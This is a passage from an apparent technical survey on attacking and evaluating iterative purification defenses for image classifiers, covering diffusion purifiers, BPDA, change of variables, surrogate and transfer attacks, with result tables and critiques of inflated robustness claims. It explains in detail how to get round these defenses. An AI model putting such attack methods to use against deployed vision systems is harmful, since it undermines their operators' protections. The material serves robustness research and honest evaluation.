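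Croce and colleagues instead took the classifier's gradient at the intermediate images and averaged them,

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\,\Big|_{z = z_t},$$

then used $\bar g$ as the gradient at the input. The idea is to push every image on the path towards misclassification, so that the purifier has nowhere safe to stop. This is a heuristic and not a better estimate of the true derivative.

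With 1,000 attack iterations, robust accuracy fell to 3.7%, compared with 0% for the classifier without the purifier. Unlike the original attack, the new one also targeted the full defense and ran for far longer, so the drop doesn't show how much the averaging contributed. They recommend intermediate states as one option when a loop is not differentiable or is so long that its gradient vanishes.

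### DiffAttack's loss at every denoising step

The same trick is harder to apply to a diffusion purifier, because its intermediate images are noisy and a classifier trained on clean images gives poor gradients on them. Kang and colleagues considered training a separate classifier for each noise level but judged that it would take too much computation. DiffAttack instead uses a loss that needs no classifier.

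A diffusion purifier passes through each noise level twice, once while it adds noise and once while it removes it. Let $x_t$ be the image at level $t$ on the way up and $x'_t$ the image at the same level on the way down. If purification works well, the two should look like samples from the same distribution. DiffAttack tries to drive them apart by maximising

$$L_{\text{cls}} + w\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\alpha(t)\, d(x_t, x'_t)\right],$$

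where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss, $d$ a distance, $\alpha(t)$ a weight for each level and $w$ the strength of the extra term. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_t$ stands for an average over noise levels, and the attack also averages over several purifications.

Kang and colleagues added this term to counter the vanishing or exploding gradients they expected in so deep a loop. A loss on an early denoising state has a much shorter path to the image. They also prove that the distance between the distributions of $x_t$ and $x'_t$ cannot be large unless the diffusion model estimates its denoising direction badly. This supports the idea that the loss disrupts the purifier, but it does not imply that the classifier then gives a wrong label, so the attack still needs $L_{\text{cls}}$.

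They tested where the extra loss works best by applying it to the same number of steps in different places. Spreading the steps evenly over the whole process worked better than concentrating them in the first or last third. They argue that a loss on early states gives no guidance for the later steps, while a loss on late states has to be backpropagated through more steps.

On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, all three classifiers that Kang and colleagues tested behind diffusion purifiers were 10 to 13 points less accurate under DiffAttack than under the adjoint attack. Several differences between the attacks could contribute to this gap. For example, DiffAttack kept optimizing images after the classifier had mislabelled them once, which matters for a random defense because the next purification might restore the right label.

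Kassis and colleagues isolated the effect of DiffAttack's extra loss by running DiffAttack and AutoAttack, a plain attack without that loss, with the same corrected gradients from DiffGrad. They evaluated both by a majority vote over the purified copies, which they consider a steadier measure than counting a single wrong copy as a success.

| Purifier, data and classifier | Plain attack, robust accuracy | DiffAttack, robust accuracy |
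|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 39.45% | 39.45% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 16.80% | 14.45% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, DeiT-S | 32.81% | 42.21% |

The extra loss made no difference on DiffPure with CIFAR-10. On GDMP, adding it fooled the defense on six more of the 256 images, which could easily be chance. On ImageNet, the plain attack fooled the defense on 24 more images than the attack with the extra loss. DiffHammer, which tries to exclude misleading gradients from some purification paths, was no better than the plain attack overall, fooling DiffPure on three more images and GDMP on 22 fewer.

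Kassis and colleagues conclude that accurate gradients already steer the diffusion model towards harmful outputs, and that the extra loss pulls the attack away from its goal. The ImageNet result is consistent with this, though a different weight $w$ might have changed that result. The loss probably helped in 2023 because it compensated for poor gradients.

### Classifiers with recurrent feedback

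Huang and colleagues attacked CNN-F through its first pass alone and through the whole loop, which they call end-to-end. They ran each attack with both PGD and the gradient-free SPSA. The table gives their results for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose prediction can come from either its last output or the average of all its outputs.

| Output that the network uses | PGD, first pass | PGD, end-to-end | SPSA, first pass | SPSA, end-to-end |
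|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last iteration | 48.90% | 49.35% | 68.75% | 51.46% |
| Average of all iterations | 48.72% | 55.02% | 71.56% | 58.83% |

Targeting the whole loop let SPSA lower accuracy by a further 17 points for the last output and 13 for the average. An attacker should expect this, since the end-to-end loss is the one the network uses. PGD gained nothing from the same change and did worse on the averaged output. The end-to-end loss was therefore a good target, but backpropagation through the loop gave a poor gradient for it.

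The design of the network's activations supports the suspicion that they are to blame. CNN-F replaces the usual ReLU with one that depends on the sign of the feedback signal $g$. It outputs $\max(f, 0)$ if $g \geq 0$ and $\max(-f, 0)$ if $g < 0$. With $f = 2$, moving $g$ from 0.01 to −0.01 changes the output from 2 to 0, yet the derivative with respect to $g$ is zero on both sides. Backpropagation therefore misses this effect of the feedback entirely, while SPSA picks up at least some of it by comparing losses at different inputs.

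CNN-F's lowest accuracy in these tests was about 49%, compared with 42.31% for an ordinary network with the same kind of training. Part of this gain may not be real. During adversarial training, Huang and colleagues generated attacked images from the first pass only, so the network got little training against attacks on its later iterations, which PGD also attacked poorly.

This casts doubt on another of their results. They trained a small CNN-F with five iterations on clean images of clothing, attacked it with 40 steps of PGD, and found that its predictions improved with more iterations at test time. They took this to mean that the feedback corrects the attacked image. But they report only the stronger of their two attacks, which they say was the one on the first pass. If so, the attack targeted the state before any feedback, and the later iterations recovered from a perturbation that wasn't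 optimized against them.

The same mistake is easy to make with Predify, the feedback method of Choksi and colleagues. Before the first feedback step, the network is identical to the pretrained classifier it builds on, so an attack on that output is an attack on the original classifier. Testing the attack after several feedback steps measures how well it transfers to a different function. Choksi and colleagues show that feedback improves accuracy on images with Gaussian noise and moves the network's internal states closer to those for clean images. Gaussian noise isn't optimized to cause errors, so these results are little evidence of robustness to an attacker who differentiates through the feedback.

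The gradient through Predify's loop should be easier to compute than the one through CNN-F, because the image enters at every step with a large weight. Suppose Predify is at its initial settings, the prediction from the layer above matches the first layer's state perfectly, and the small error correction is ignored. The first layer then settles at its ordinary feedforward value, and the last step accounts for 80% of its dependence on the image. The last two steps account for 96%, so a short backward pass loses little at this layer.

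The error correction is the gradient of a reconstruction error, so backpropagating through it requires second derivatives, as with the guidance in GDMP. Its initial weight is only 0.01, but Choksi and colleagues also tuned the weights, so an attacker should include it.

An attack built for one number of iterations may not work at another. An evaluator can check this by building a separate attack for each iteration count and running every attack at every count. The attack built for a given count should normally be the strongest at that count. The simultaneous adjoint passed this test when Yang and colleagues ran it on their short network, since the gradient they computed from each state did the most damage to that state. CNN-F fails the test under PGD, since attacking the first pass worked at least as well against its later outputs as attacking those outputs directly.

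## Replacing the backward pass: BPDA and change of variables

Truncated attacks differentiate some steps of the loop, but an attacker can also skip the loop's derivative altogether. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018, runs the real defense in the forward pass but differentiates a simpler function in the backward pass.

### The algorithm

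Let $g$ be the whole purifying loop and $f$ the classifier behind it. The simplest version of BPDA pretends on the backward pass that $g$ is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. One PGD step then works like this:

1. Run the loop on the current image $x^k$ without recording a graph, to get the purified image $g(x^k)$.
2. Run the classifier on the purified image, compute the loss, and backpropagate through the classifier only. This gives the gradient $v$ with respect to the purified image.
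3. Treat $v$ as the gradient at the original image, and update $x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(v)\right)$.

In other words, the attacker uses

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),\,y) \;\approx\; \nabla_z L(f(z),\,y)\,\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

With BPDA, the attack needs only enough memory for one pass through the classifier, however long the loop runs. The same method was used earlier to train networks with binary units, where it is called the straight-through estimator. The attack library *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) implements BPDA as a wrapper around the defense that keeps the forward pass and replaces the backward pass.

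The general form replaces $g$ with any differentiable function $\tilde g$ that resembles it. The attacker multiplies $v$ by the transposed Jacobian of $\tilde g$ at the image. The attacker can also replace just one operation inside the defense and backpropagate exactly through the rest.

Athalye and colleagues used the general form of BPDA on thermometer encoding, a defense that turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel doesn't change the code, so the derivative is zero. On the backward pass, they replaced each jump in the encoding with a ramp. For a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training, BPDA reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031, where the designers' own attack had left 50%. With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the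 encoding.

The replacement has to be used only in the backward pass. An attacker who uses the identity in both passes is attacking the undefended classifier and hoping that the result carries over. With the real defense in the forward pass, the attacker evaluates the classifier's gradient at the image the classifier will receive, and adjusts each step to what the defense did to the previous one. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the defense in both passes, the attack was many times less effective on thermometer encoding and did not work at all on a purifier called PixelDefend.

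### Close in value, far in slope

The identity is used for the backward pass because a purifier $g$ should return roughly the image it received, so $g(x) \approx x$. This doesn't guarantee that the derivative of $g$ is close to 1. Rounding colour values to 256 levels moves each one by at most 0.002, but the derivative of the rounding is zero almost everywhere. The identity is more useful than the true derivative in this case, because it describes the trend across many levels.

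The identity can also be the worse choice. Suppose an image has two pixels, and each step of the loop moves both halfway towards their average. If clean images have two equal pixels, the loop returns them unchanged. Let the loss be $3p - q$, where $p$ and $q$ are the purified pixels.

The gradient at the purified image is (3, −1), so identity BPDA raises the first pixel by the full budget $\epsilon$ and lowers the second by $\epsilon$. This leaves the average unchanged, and the loop removes the difference between the pixels. The exact gradient after many steps is close to (1, 1), so an attack that uses it raises both pixels. The loop cannot remove that change, because the result looks like a brighter clean image.

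| Steps in the loop | Rise in loss, identity BPDA | Rise in loss, exact gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4ε | 4ε |
| 1 | 2ε | 2ε |
| 2 | ε | 2ε |
| 5 | 0.13ε | 2ε |
| 10 | 0.004ε | 2ε |

After ten steps, BPDA finds almost no adversarial examples. More PGD steps do not help because the gradient at the purified image never changes. This fits a warning from Croce and colleagues that identity BPDA can be weaker against procedures with many iterations.

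The double-well loop shows the opposite. It sends an input of 0.02 to almost 1, far from where it started, and its exact gradient may underflow to zero after 600 steps. Identity BPDA replaces that tiny derivative with 1, and PGD flips the answer. The identity works here because lowering the loop's input never raises its output.

Identity BPDA can fail against a defense that satisfies $g(x) \approx x$ and succeed against one that doesn't. It succeeds when a change that raises the loss at the purified image also raises it when added to the input and passed through the loop.

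### Defenses that fell to BPDA

PixelDefend, from 2018, purifies an image with a generative model that estimates how probable each pixel value is, given the pixels it has already seen. It searches greedily, pixel by pixel, for the most probable image within a small distance of the input. Its designers reported that PixelDefend with an ordinary classifier had 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. They dismissed an attack through the whole loop because of vanishing gradients and the computation required.

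Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend with BPDA and reduced accuracy to 9%, compared with 95% on clean images. They also put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier and found no gain over that classifier alone. They used a newer version of the generative model because a trained copy was available, but this is unlikely to explain a drop of 37 points. BPDA suits PixelDefend because the defense is only allowed to move the image a short distance, so much of the attacker's change can survive.

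HD, a purifier from 2021, also stays near its input. It takes 20 PGD steps that raise the classifier's loss summed over all classes, and changes no pixel by more than 8/255. Croce and colleagues tested it with a classifier that had 63.0% robust accuracy by itself. HD appeared to raise this to 65.9% when the adversarial images were computed against the classifier alone, but accuracy was only 61.1% when they were computed by running BPDA on a five-step version of HD and then tested on the full version.

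Closed-loop control, the defense from the previous section that adds a correction to each layer's output, fails for a different reason. Its designers argued that an adaptive attacker would have to drive every correction towards zero, but Croce and colleagues replied that a defense can fail even when its corrections are nonzero.

The truncated gradient that cut the defense's accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5% is a form of BPDA. The attacker doesn't have to assume that the defense returns its input, because the image enters the last pass directly and the gradient along that route is exact. This gradient omits only how the corrections change with the image.

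### Searching among images the purifier leaves alone

BPDA changes the derivative of the loop. A change of variables removes the loop from the problem. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the purifier does not alter,

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for every } z,$$

and writes the attacked image as $x = h(z)$. The defended classifier then computes $f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$, so the attacker can optimize $z$ with an ordinary gradient through $h$ and $f$.

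In the two-pixel example, $h(m) = (m, m)$ works. The loss becomes $3m - m = 2m$, and raising $m$ by $\epsilon$ gives the full increase of $2\epsilon$ that BPDA missed. A change of variables needs a continuous set of images that the defense leaves unaltered, and this set must pass near the image under attack. The method therefore can't be used on the double well, which has only three fixed points.

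Athalye and colleagues applied this to Defense-GAN, a 2018 defense for handwritten digits. Defense-GAN has a generator $G$, a network that turns a short vector $z$, the latent code, into a realistic image. The images that $G$ can produce form a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. To classify an image, the defense looks for the code whose generated image lies nearest,

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2,$$

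and passes $G(z^*)$ to the classifier. It finds the code by many steps of gradient descent from several random starting points.

Its designers had attacked it by unrolling the gradient descent. Even with no limit on the size of the change, the attack succeeded on at most 30% of images, and on under 5% against the strongest model. An attacker without a limit can replace the image with a different digit, so the low success rate shows that the unrolled gradient was broken.

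If $G$ itself can produce an adversarial image, projection offers no protection. A perfect projector would find that the nearest point on the manifold is the image itself and would hand it on unchanged. Athalye and colleagues therefore searched over codes, minimising

$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is small when the classifier is wrong and $c$ balances the two goals. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it neither vanishes nor explodes. The search succeeded on every image. The average distance from the original was 0.0027, against 0.0019 for the classifier without a defense, measured as Euclidean length divided by the 784 pixels. Restricting the attacker to the manifold made attacks harder, but only by a factor of about 1.5.

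These images did not fool the real Defense-GAN because its gradient descent projects imperfectly, often returning a different image when given one already on the manifold. Athalye and colleagues then used identity BPDA, which reduced the defense's accuracy to 55% at a distance of up to 0.0051. Defense-GAN was the only one of the seven defenses with obfuscated gradients that they broke just partially.

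Part of the difficulty is probably the one in the two-pixel example. The projection keeps only changes that lie along the manifold, while the identity gradient contains many that don't. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, give evidence for this in the 2019 revision of their paper. They went back to searching over codes but required the attack to tolerate a sloppy projector:

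$$\max_z\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\ell'\left(G(z) + \sigma\,\frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\right)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|G(z)-x\|_2}{784} \le 0.0051.$$

Here $\ell'$ is large when the classifier is wrong, $\tau$ is random noise, and $\sigma$ sets its length. The attack averages over 100 noise draws at each step, so it searches for an image whose neighbors are also misclassified. The classifier is then still wrong if the projector returns a point slightly away from that image.

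This cut Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3% under Athalye and colleagues' settings, in which the defense runs 20,000 steps of gradient descent. The defense's original settings use 200 steps, and its projections vary more from run to run. Trying several noise lengths for each image cut accuracy under those settings to 5%. The attack never differentiates the projection.

Both attacks have a large perturbation budget of 0.0051 per pixel. This is a Euclidean distance of about 4, while a distance of 1.45 was enough on average to fool the undefended classifier. BPDA still failed on more than half the images, which suggests that its gradient was poor.

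### Where direct gradients did better

Diffusion-based purifiers are harder to attack with BPDA. Before 2023, most evaluators still regarded BPDA as the strongest white-box attack on them, because computing the full gradient took too much memory. Lee and Kim compared BPDA with gradients through the defense. They computed those gradients by direct backpropagation where it fitted in memory, and through a shorter surrogate process for DiffPure and GDMP. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

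| Defense | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, direct or surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0% |

Croce and colleagues cut the reported robust accuracy of the purifier ADP from 69.71% to 33.7%. ADP's designers had attacked it with BPDA, although every step of its loop is differentiable. Croce and colleagues instead ran ten steps of APGD through the real loop, averaging each gradient over 200 random draws. Two teams using direct gradients thus got results within a quarter of a percentage point of each other.

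The right-hand column has a slight advantage because it gives the lower of the PGD and AutoAttack results. Li and colleagues also object that a surrogate process does not give the full gradient of DiffPure. But their full-gradient attack came within about a point of the surrogate's result, so the objection makes little difference to the comparison. The later experiments with DiffBreak's corrected gradients show a similar gap under one counting rule, with the full gradient leaving about half as much accuracy as BPDA for DiffPure and about a quarter as much for GDMP.

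The four defenses rebuild more of the input than PixelDefend and HD do. ADP first adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, eight times the attacker's budget. DiffPure's noise is about 0.16 on the same scale, or five times the budget. The denoiser then reconstructs the image from what is left, and most of the fine detail that the attacker added disappears. The output can look just like the input even though its derivative is close to zero in most directions, as it is for the difference between the two pixels in the averaging loop. Ordinary classifiers are often most sensitive in those directions, so an attack with the identity gradient uses much of its budget on changes that the purifier removes.

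DISCO, which rebuilds the image with a learned function instead of diffusion, fell from 47.18% to 0%, the most complete failure of the four. The mismatch between the true derivative and the identity therefore matters more than the diffusion process itself. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, rate BPDA as suitable for non-differentiable purifiers and ineffective against diffusion-based ones, which broadly matches this pattern.

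The original Langevin purifier complicates this explanation. It uses kinked activations and its exact derivative is the identity, yet the defense still kept more than 50% accuracy against BPDA. The derivative is a poor guide for the attack because it omits the jumps at the kinks.

Athalye and colleagues had no exact gradient to compare with their BPDA result on PixelDefend. This hardly mattered because BPDA had already reduced accuracy to 9%, so a better attack could have lowered it by only nine more points. The lack of an exact gradient matters more when accuracy under BPDA is high, because a better attack could lower it much further.

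### Substitutes that lose to the identity

A more elaborate substitute for the backward pass does not always work better. The Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies randomly chosen transformations to an image in random order before classifying it. These include JPEG compression, swirling, zooming, noise and greyscale conversion, according to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020). BaRT's designers attacked it with BPDA, using a trained network to imitate each transformation on the backward pass, and averaged the gradients over random draws.

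*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) re-implemented the defense and found this attack far weaker than one that used exact gradients for differentiable transformations and BPDA only for the rest. The trained substitutes did worse than even the identity. Some imitated their transformation poorly, and they had been trained on unaltered images, whereas the attack gave them images that earlier transformations had already changed. The paper concludes that the original evaluation was too optimistic.

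The same problem affects substitutes inside a loop, where the state drifts away from the states the substitute was designed for. It is therefore safer to replace only the operations without a usable derivative and backpropagate through the rest.

### Defenses built to be unlike the identity

Once BPDA was known, some designers built defenses meant to violate its assumption. The defense in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (Xiao and Zheng, 2019) attacks the incoming image instead of purifying it. It takes 13 PGD steps against a small second network and moves pixels by up to 0.2, more than six times the attacker's budget. The main classifier trains on images altered this way. The loop starts at a random point, and each step uses a sign function and a projection, so ordinary backpropagation returns a wrong gradient.

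They trained the second network for different lengths of time and measured how far the defense's average output lay from its input. With an untrained network, the largest pixel difference averaged 0.005, and accuracy under identity BPDA was 30.6%. After ten passes through the training data, the difference was 0.130 and accuracy was 62.3%. An adversarially trained network gave the largest difference and 80.5% accuracy. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 81.6% and 83.0% throughout.

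Xiao and Zheng present this as a guide to building stronger defenses, but it shows at least as well that BPDA gets worse with each successive model, because its central assumption fails by a larger margin each time. They also tried the general form, replacing the sign function in every step with a smooth curve. This found adversarial images when the loop ran for one or two steps but hardly any beyond four, which they attribute to approximation errors accumulating from step to step.

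For a change of variables, they trained a network $h$ to reproduce the defense's output. It imitated the defense well on its training images but badly on new ones, and the resulting attack lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. This result rules out only that particular $h$. They argue that a good $h$ would be extremely hard to find, which is plausible but not proven.

The designers' strongest attack used adversarial images from an independently trained classifier. It left 78.1% accuracy, slightly less than the 80.2% that remained under every form of BPDA. Athalye and colleagues count it as a sign of obfuscated gradients when an attack without access to the defense beats one with full access. The 78.1% comes from the designers' own attacks, and none of their white-box gradients was good.

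In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) used this premise to set design rules for a defense. Its preprocessing should preserve the classifier's predictions, produce an image far from the original, be random, and have no derivative. To meet these conditions, they used a compression method followed by random rescaling or random distortion. They report that 10,000 rounds of BPDA with averaging succeeded on fewer than 7% of images.

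Using targeted attacks, in which only one chosen wrong label counts as success, weakens this result. Athalye and colleagues point out that targeted attacks are harder for an attacker, so a defender should show robustness to untargeted ones. Robust accuracy could therefore be much lower than 93%, even though the targeted attacks succeeded only 7% of the time.

The design also rules out only attacks that substitute the identity for the whole chain. Random rescaling is differentiable, and Athalye and colleagues had already broken a defense made of random rescaling and padding by differentiating through it. An attacker could do the same here and substitute the identity only for the compression, which changes the image far less than the whole chain does.

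Other recent purifiers are not designed to defeat BPDA but are still evaluated with it. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) reports 83.20% under BPDA for its purifier, COUP, against 81.40% for DiffPure and 76.22% for GDMP. GDMP is about five points behind DiffPure in this comparison but 23 points behind in Lee and Kim's table, which uses better gradients. With distortions of that size, COUP's lead of 1.8 points is no evidence that it is the more robust purifier.

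*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) states that identity BPDA ignores the purifier's effect on the gradient, but still includes it among its adaptive attacks. *TARO* (2026) runs BPDA with 50 iterations and 15 random draws alongside a PGD attack, which is a reasonable way to use BPDA as one test among several.

*PurSAMERE* (2026) depends on it more heavily. Its white-box attack uses the identity because the purifier clips its state and optimizes iteratively, which the paper describes as not readily differentiable. But an attacker can backpropagate through both operations. Clipping has a derivative of 1 inside the permitted range and 0 outside, and the optimization can be differentiated one checkpointed step at a time using second derivatives. If the zeros from clipping block the gradient, the attacker can use the identity for clipping alone.

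## Surrogate models, transfer and attacks without gradients

BPDA runs the real defense in the forward pass and replaces only its derivative, whereas a surrogate replaces the defense in both passes. The attacker builds the adversarial image on a simpler model or a shorter process, and runs the real defense only at the end to check whether the image fools it. This can give an exact gradient, but of the surrogate rather than the defense. The attack works only if the image transfers, meaning that it fools the defense as well as the surrogate.

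### Fewer, larger denoising steps

Lee and Kim built their surrogate for DiffPure from a property of diffusion models. Let $z$ be the current noisy image and $\alpha$ the number that sets how much of the original image remains in it. The network estimates the noise $\hat\epsilon$ in $z$, which gives an estimate of the clean image:

$$\hat x = \frac{z - \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha}}.$$

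The purifier then puts some of the noise back to reach a state at a lower noise level, with its own value $\alpha'$:

$$z' = \sqrt{\alpha'}\,\hat x + \sqrt{1-\alpha'}\;\hat\epsilon.$$

Random samplers replace part of $\hat\epsilon$ here with fresh noise. The formula doesn't require the two noise levels to be close together. DiffPure can go from diffusion time 0.1 to 0 in 100 steps of 0.001 or 20 steps of 0.005. Both remove the same total amount of noise, but the results differ because the network re-estimates the noise less often with 20 steps.

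Lee and Kim could backpropagate directly through at most 20 purification steps in 40 GB of memory. They attacked 512 CIFAR-10 images with 200 PGD steps, averaging each gradient over 20 random purifications, and tested the resulting images on the full 100-step defense. Robust accuracy was 46.84%, compared with 74.38% with adjoint gradients.

This comparison can't isolate the adjoint method's errors, because the surrogate is a different function with less randomness. Lee and Kim also attacked a purifier that adds no fresh noise while denoising and takes ten steps, few enough to backpropagate through in full.

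| Gradient used by the attack | Random purifier, 100 steps | Purifier without fresh noise, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 74.38% | 70.47% |
| Backpropagation through 20 steps | 46.84% | not tested |
| Backpropagation through 10 steps | 50.12% | 35.96% (the full process) |
| Backpropagation through 4 steps | 62.93% | 36.41% |

For the purifier without fresh noise, full backpropagation beat the adjoint method by 34 points, so most of the adjoint method's weakness there must come from its gradient. Cutting the ten steps to four made almost no difference for this purifier, but it weakened the attack on the random purifier by 13 points.

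Random sampling probably works too badly in so few steps. Li and colleagues found that DiffPure with a random sampler classified 90.49% of clean images correctly with 100 steps, 68.75% with five and 29.10% with two. With a sampler that adds no fresh noise, accuracy stayed above 91% even with a single step. A four-step surrogate with random sampling therefore mislabels many images before any attack, and its gradient is that of a defense that works poorly.

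An attacker can use a noise-free surrogate against a random defense. In one of Lee and Kim's tests, robust accuracy was 46.68% under this attack, compared with 44.77% when the attack used the same kind of sampler as the defense.

On the larger classifier that Li and colleagues used, the surrogate attack left 51.13% robust accuracy, while their full-gradient attack left 45.83%. Both attacks used 200 PGD steps and 20 noise draws, so using the full gradient lowered accuracy by about five more points. The surrogate attack's 46.84% came from a smaller classifier, so it can't be compared directly with the 45.83%.

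The choice of surrogate also matters. Lee and Kim designed a purifier that adds and removes noise eight times, with 470 denoising steps in total. They attacked it with six surrogates, and its robust accuracy ranged from 55.82% to 62.73%. The most effective surrogate used only three rounds, with one, one and five denoising steps. They correctly reported the lowest figure, which put their purifier nine points ahead of DiffPure. But they never attacked their purifier with a full gradient, so that lead is uncertain.

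As Du and colleagues argue, checkpointing has since removed the memory limit that made surrogates necessary, but some evaluators still rely on them. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) states that the full gradient of GDMP is impossible to calculate, and its PGD attack uses six denoising steps per round instead of 36. Surrogates are still useful for quickly testing attack settings before running an exact attack.

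### The hedge defense

A short copy of a loop can also help when the loop has no useful derivative, as with HD, the hedge defense from the previous section. HD takes 20 PGD steps that raise the classifier's loss summed over all classes, and it changes no pixel by more than 8/255.

Wu and colleagues, who designed HD, reasoned that wrongly classified images have stronger gradients than correctly classified ones, so this push should change wrong predictions and leave correct ones mostly unchanged. HD starts from a random point and uses a step size of 4/255. With HD, classification is 46 times slower than with the classifier alone.

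Croce and colleagues attacked a copy of HD that takes only five steps. Two steps in the same direction move a pixel by the full 8/255, so the copy can change an image as much as the original. They used the identity function for the backward pass, averaged each gradient over four random starts, and aimed at five wrong classes in turn. Then they tested the resulting images on the full 20-step defense, with three different classifiers behind it.

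| Classifier alone | HD, images built on the classifier | HD, images built on the five-step copy | HD, counting an image as robust only if it survives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.6% | 59.2% |
| 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.8% | 45.2% |

HD seems to add 3 to 9 points when the attacker ignores it, but almost all of that gain disappears under the attack on the short copy. The two-point loss in the first row is 20 images out of 1,000, which is weak evidence that HD does harm. Wu and colleagues had not released their code, so Croce and colleagues wrote their own version, which gave about the same result as the original on the same kind of test.

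### Transfer from the undefended classifier

The simplest surrogate is the classifier without its defense. The attacker needs to run the loop only for the final test. *PurSAMERE* (2026) still includes this attack, with 20 PGD steps, alongside its BPDA tests. The attack is a sensible baseline because a defense that fails against it needs no further testing.

AutoAttack can spoil the result because by default it returns the original image if its attack fails, as it did in the SODEF test. Suppose a surrogate classifier withstands AutoAttack on 600 of 1,000 images. The evaluator then passes 600 clean images to the defended classifier, which gets most of them right. Its measured accuracy is therefore unlikely to fall much below 60%, however weak the defense is.

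For HD with the first classifier in the table, Croce and colleagues measured 69.2% accuracy under attack when the software returned only successful attacks, its default, and 65.9% when it returned the images with the highest loss. The same default had inflated SODEF's score by about nine points.

It also explains an odd result for a 2021 defense by Mao and colleagues, which takes 40 PGD steps to restore structure that an attack has disturbed. They built all their adversarial images on the undefended classifier and reported 67.79% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but 64.64% under ordinary PGD, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. Croce and colleagues got 63.9% with transferred images that kept their perturbations, and 58.4% when they attacked the defense directly. The undefended classifier had 59.4% robust accuracy.

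Failed perturbations are worth keeping because they often bring an image close to the decision boundary, where the defense's changes may push it across. Successful ones can be too weak, because AutoAttack doesn't try to raise the classifier's confidence in a wrong label once it has found one, and the defense's loop may easily undo the error. An attacker should therefore keep raising the loss for the full number of steps and always return the image with the highest loss.

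Sometimes the classifier behind the defense isn't the best surrogate. In the original evaluation of a purifier that takes a single gradient step, images transferred from the purifier's own classifier were weaker attacks than images from another adversarially trained network. Croce and colleagues suspected that the classifier was masking its gradients. A longer attack confirmed this, cutting the classifier's accuracy to 7.7%, compared with 65.40% under a weaker attack in the original evaluation. Croce and colleagues recommend trying several public models as surrogates.

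### Shared weak directions

Transfer works if the surrogate and the defense are sensitive to the same changes. The two-pixel loop from the section on BPDA shows how much of a loop the attacker has to copy. Each step moves both pixels halfway towards their average, and the loss is $3p - q$. The real defense runs ten steps, and each surrogate runs fewer:

| Surrogate | Change to $p$ and $q$ | Rise in loss through the real loop |
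|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | $+\epsilon$, $-\epsilon$ | 0.004ε |
| One step | $+\epsilon$, none | ε |
| Two steps | $+\epsilon$, $+\epsilon$ | 2ε, the maximum |

The classifier is most sensitive to the difference between the two pixels, but the loop erases that difference. Two steps are enough for the attacker to see that brightening both pixels works better.

Transfer from the classifier can greatly overestimate robustness, as it did for AID-purifier, a defense from 2021. AID-purifier uses a second network to estimate whether an image has been attacked, then changes the image in ten steps to lower that estimate. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, Croce and colleagues measured 62.0% accuracy on images transferred from the undefended classifier at a budget of 12/255. A direct attack with BPDA left 29.1%, and a longer one left 25.0%. The classifier alone had 10.5%, so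 the defense appeared to add over 50 points under transfer but added at most 15.

The gap is wider still for diffusion purifiers, because denoising usually removes perturbations that weren't optimized to survive it. Li and colleagues found that DiffPure with five denoising steps was 90.16% accurate on adversarial images crafted on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 92.51% on clean images. Their attack through the purifier reduced accuracy to 42.2%.

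A purifier can be a much better surrogate for other purifiers. Wang and colleagues built adversarial images on a diffusion purifier without fresh noise and tested them on filters, compression methods and other diffusion purifiers, with no access to those defenses. At a budget of 4/255, the images fooled the targets 80.4% of the time on average, counting only images that every system had classified correctly before the attack. They chose this small budget because a perturbation of 16/255, which is common in transfer studies, may lower accuracy just by damaging the image.

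The surrogate and the targets shared one classifier, so the attacker knew that part of each target. This doesn't fully explain the result, because weak purifiers were poor surrogates for diffusion purifiers even with the same classifier. A perturbation that survives thorough denoising will probably also survive a simple filter, while the reverse is much less likely.

An attacker could also train a network to imitate the whole defense. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) did this for several image-compression defenses and used the imitation only in the backward pass, which is a form of BPDA. This attack and direct backpropagation were the two strongest in the paper. These compression methods run once and always return the same output for the same image, so they are easier to copy than a random loop. For a random purifier, a copy that returns one image per input can at best learn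 the average output, which is usually blurrier than any image the purifier would return.

### Square and RayS

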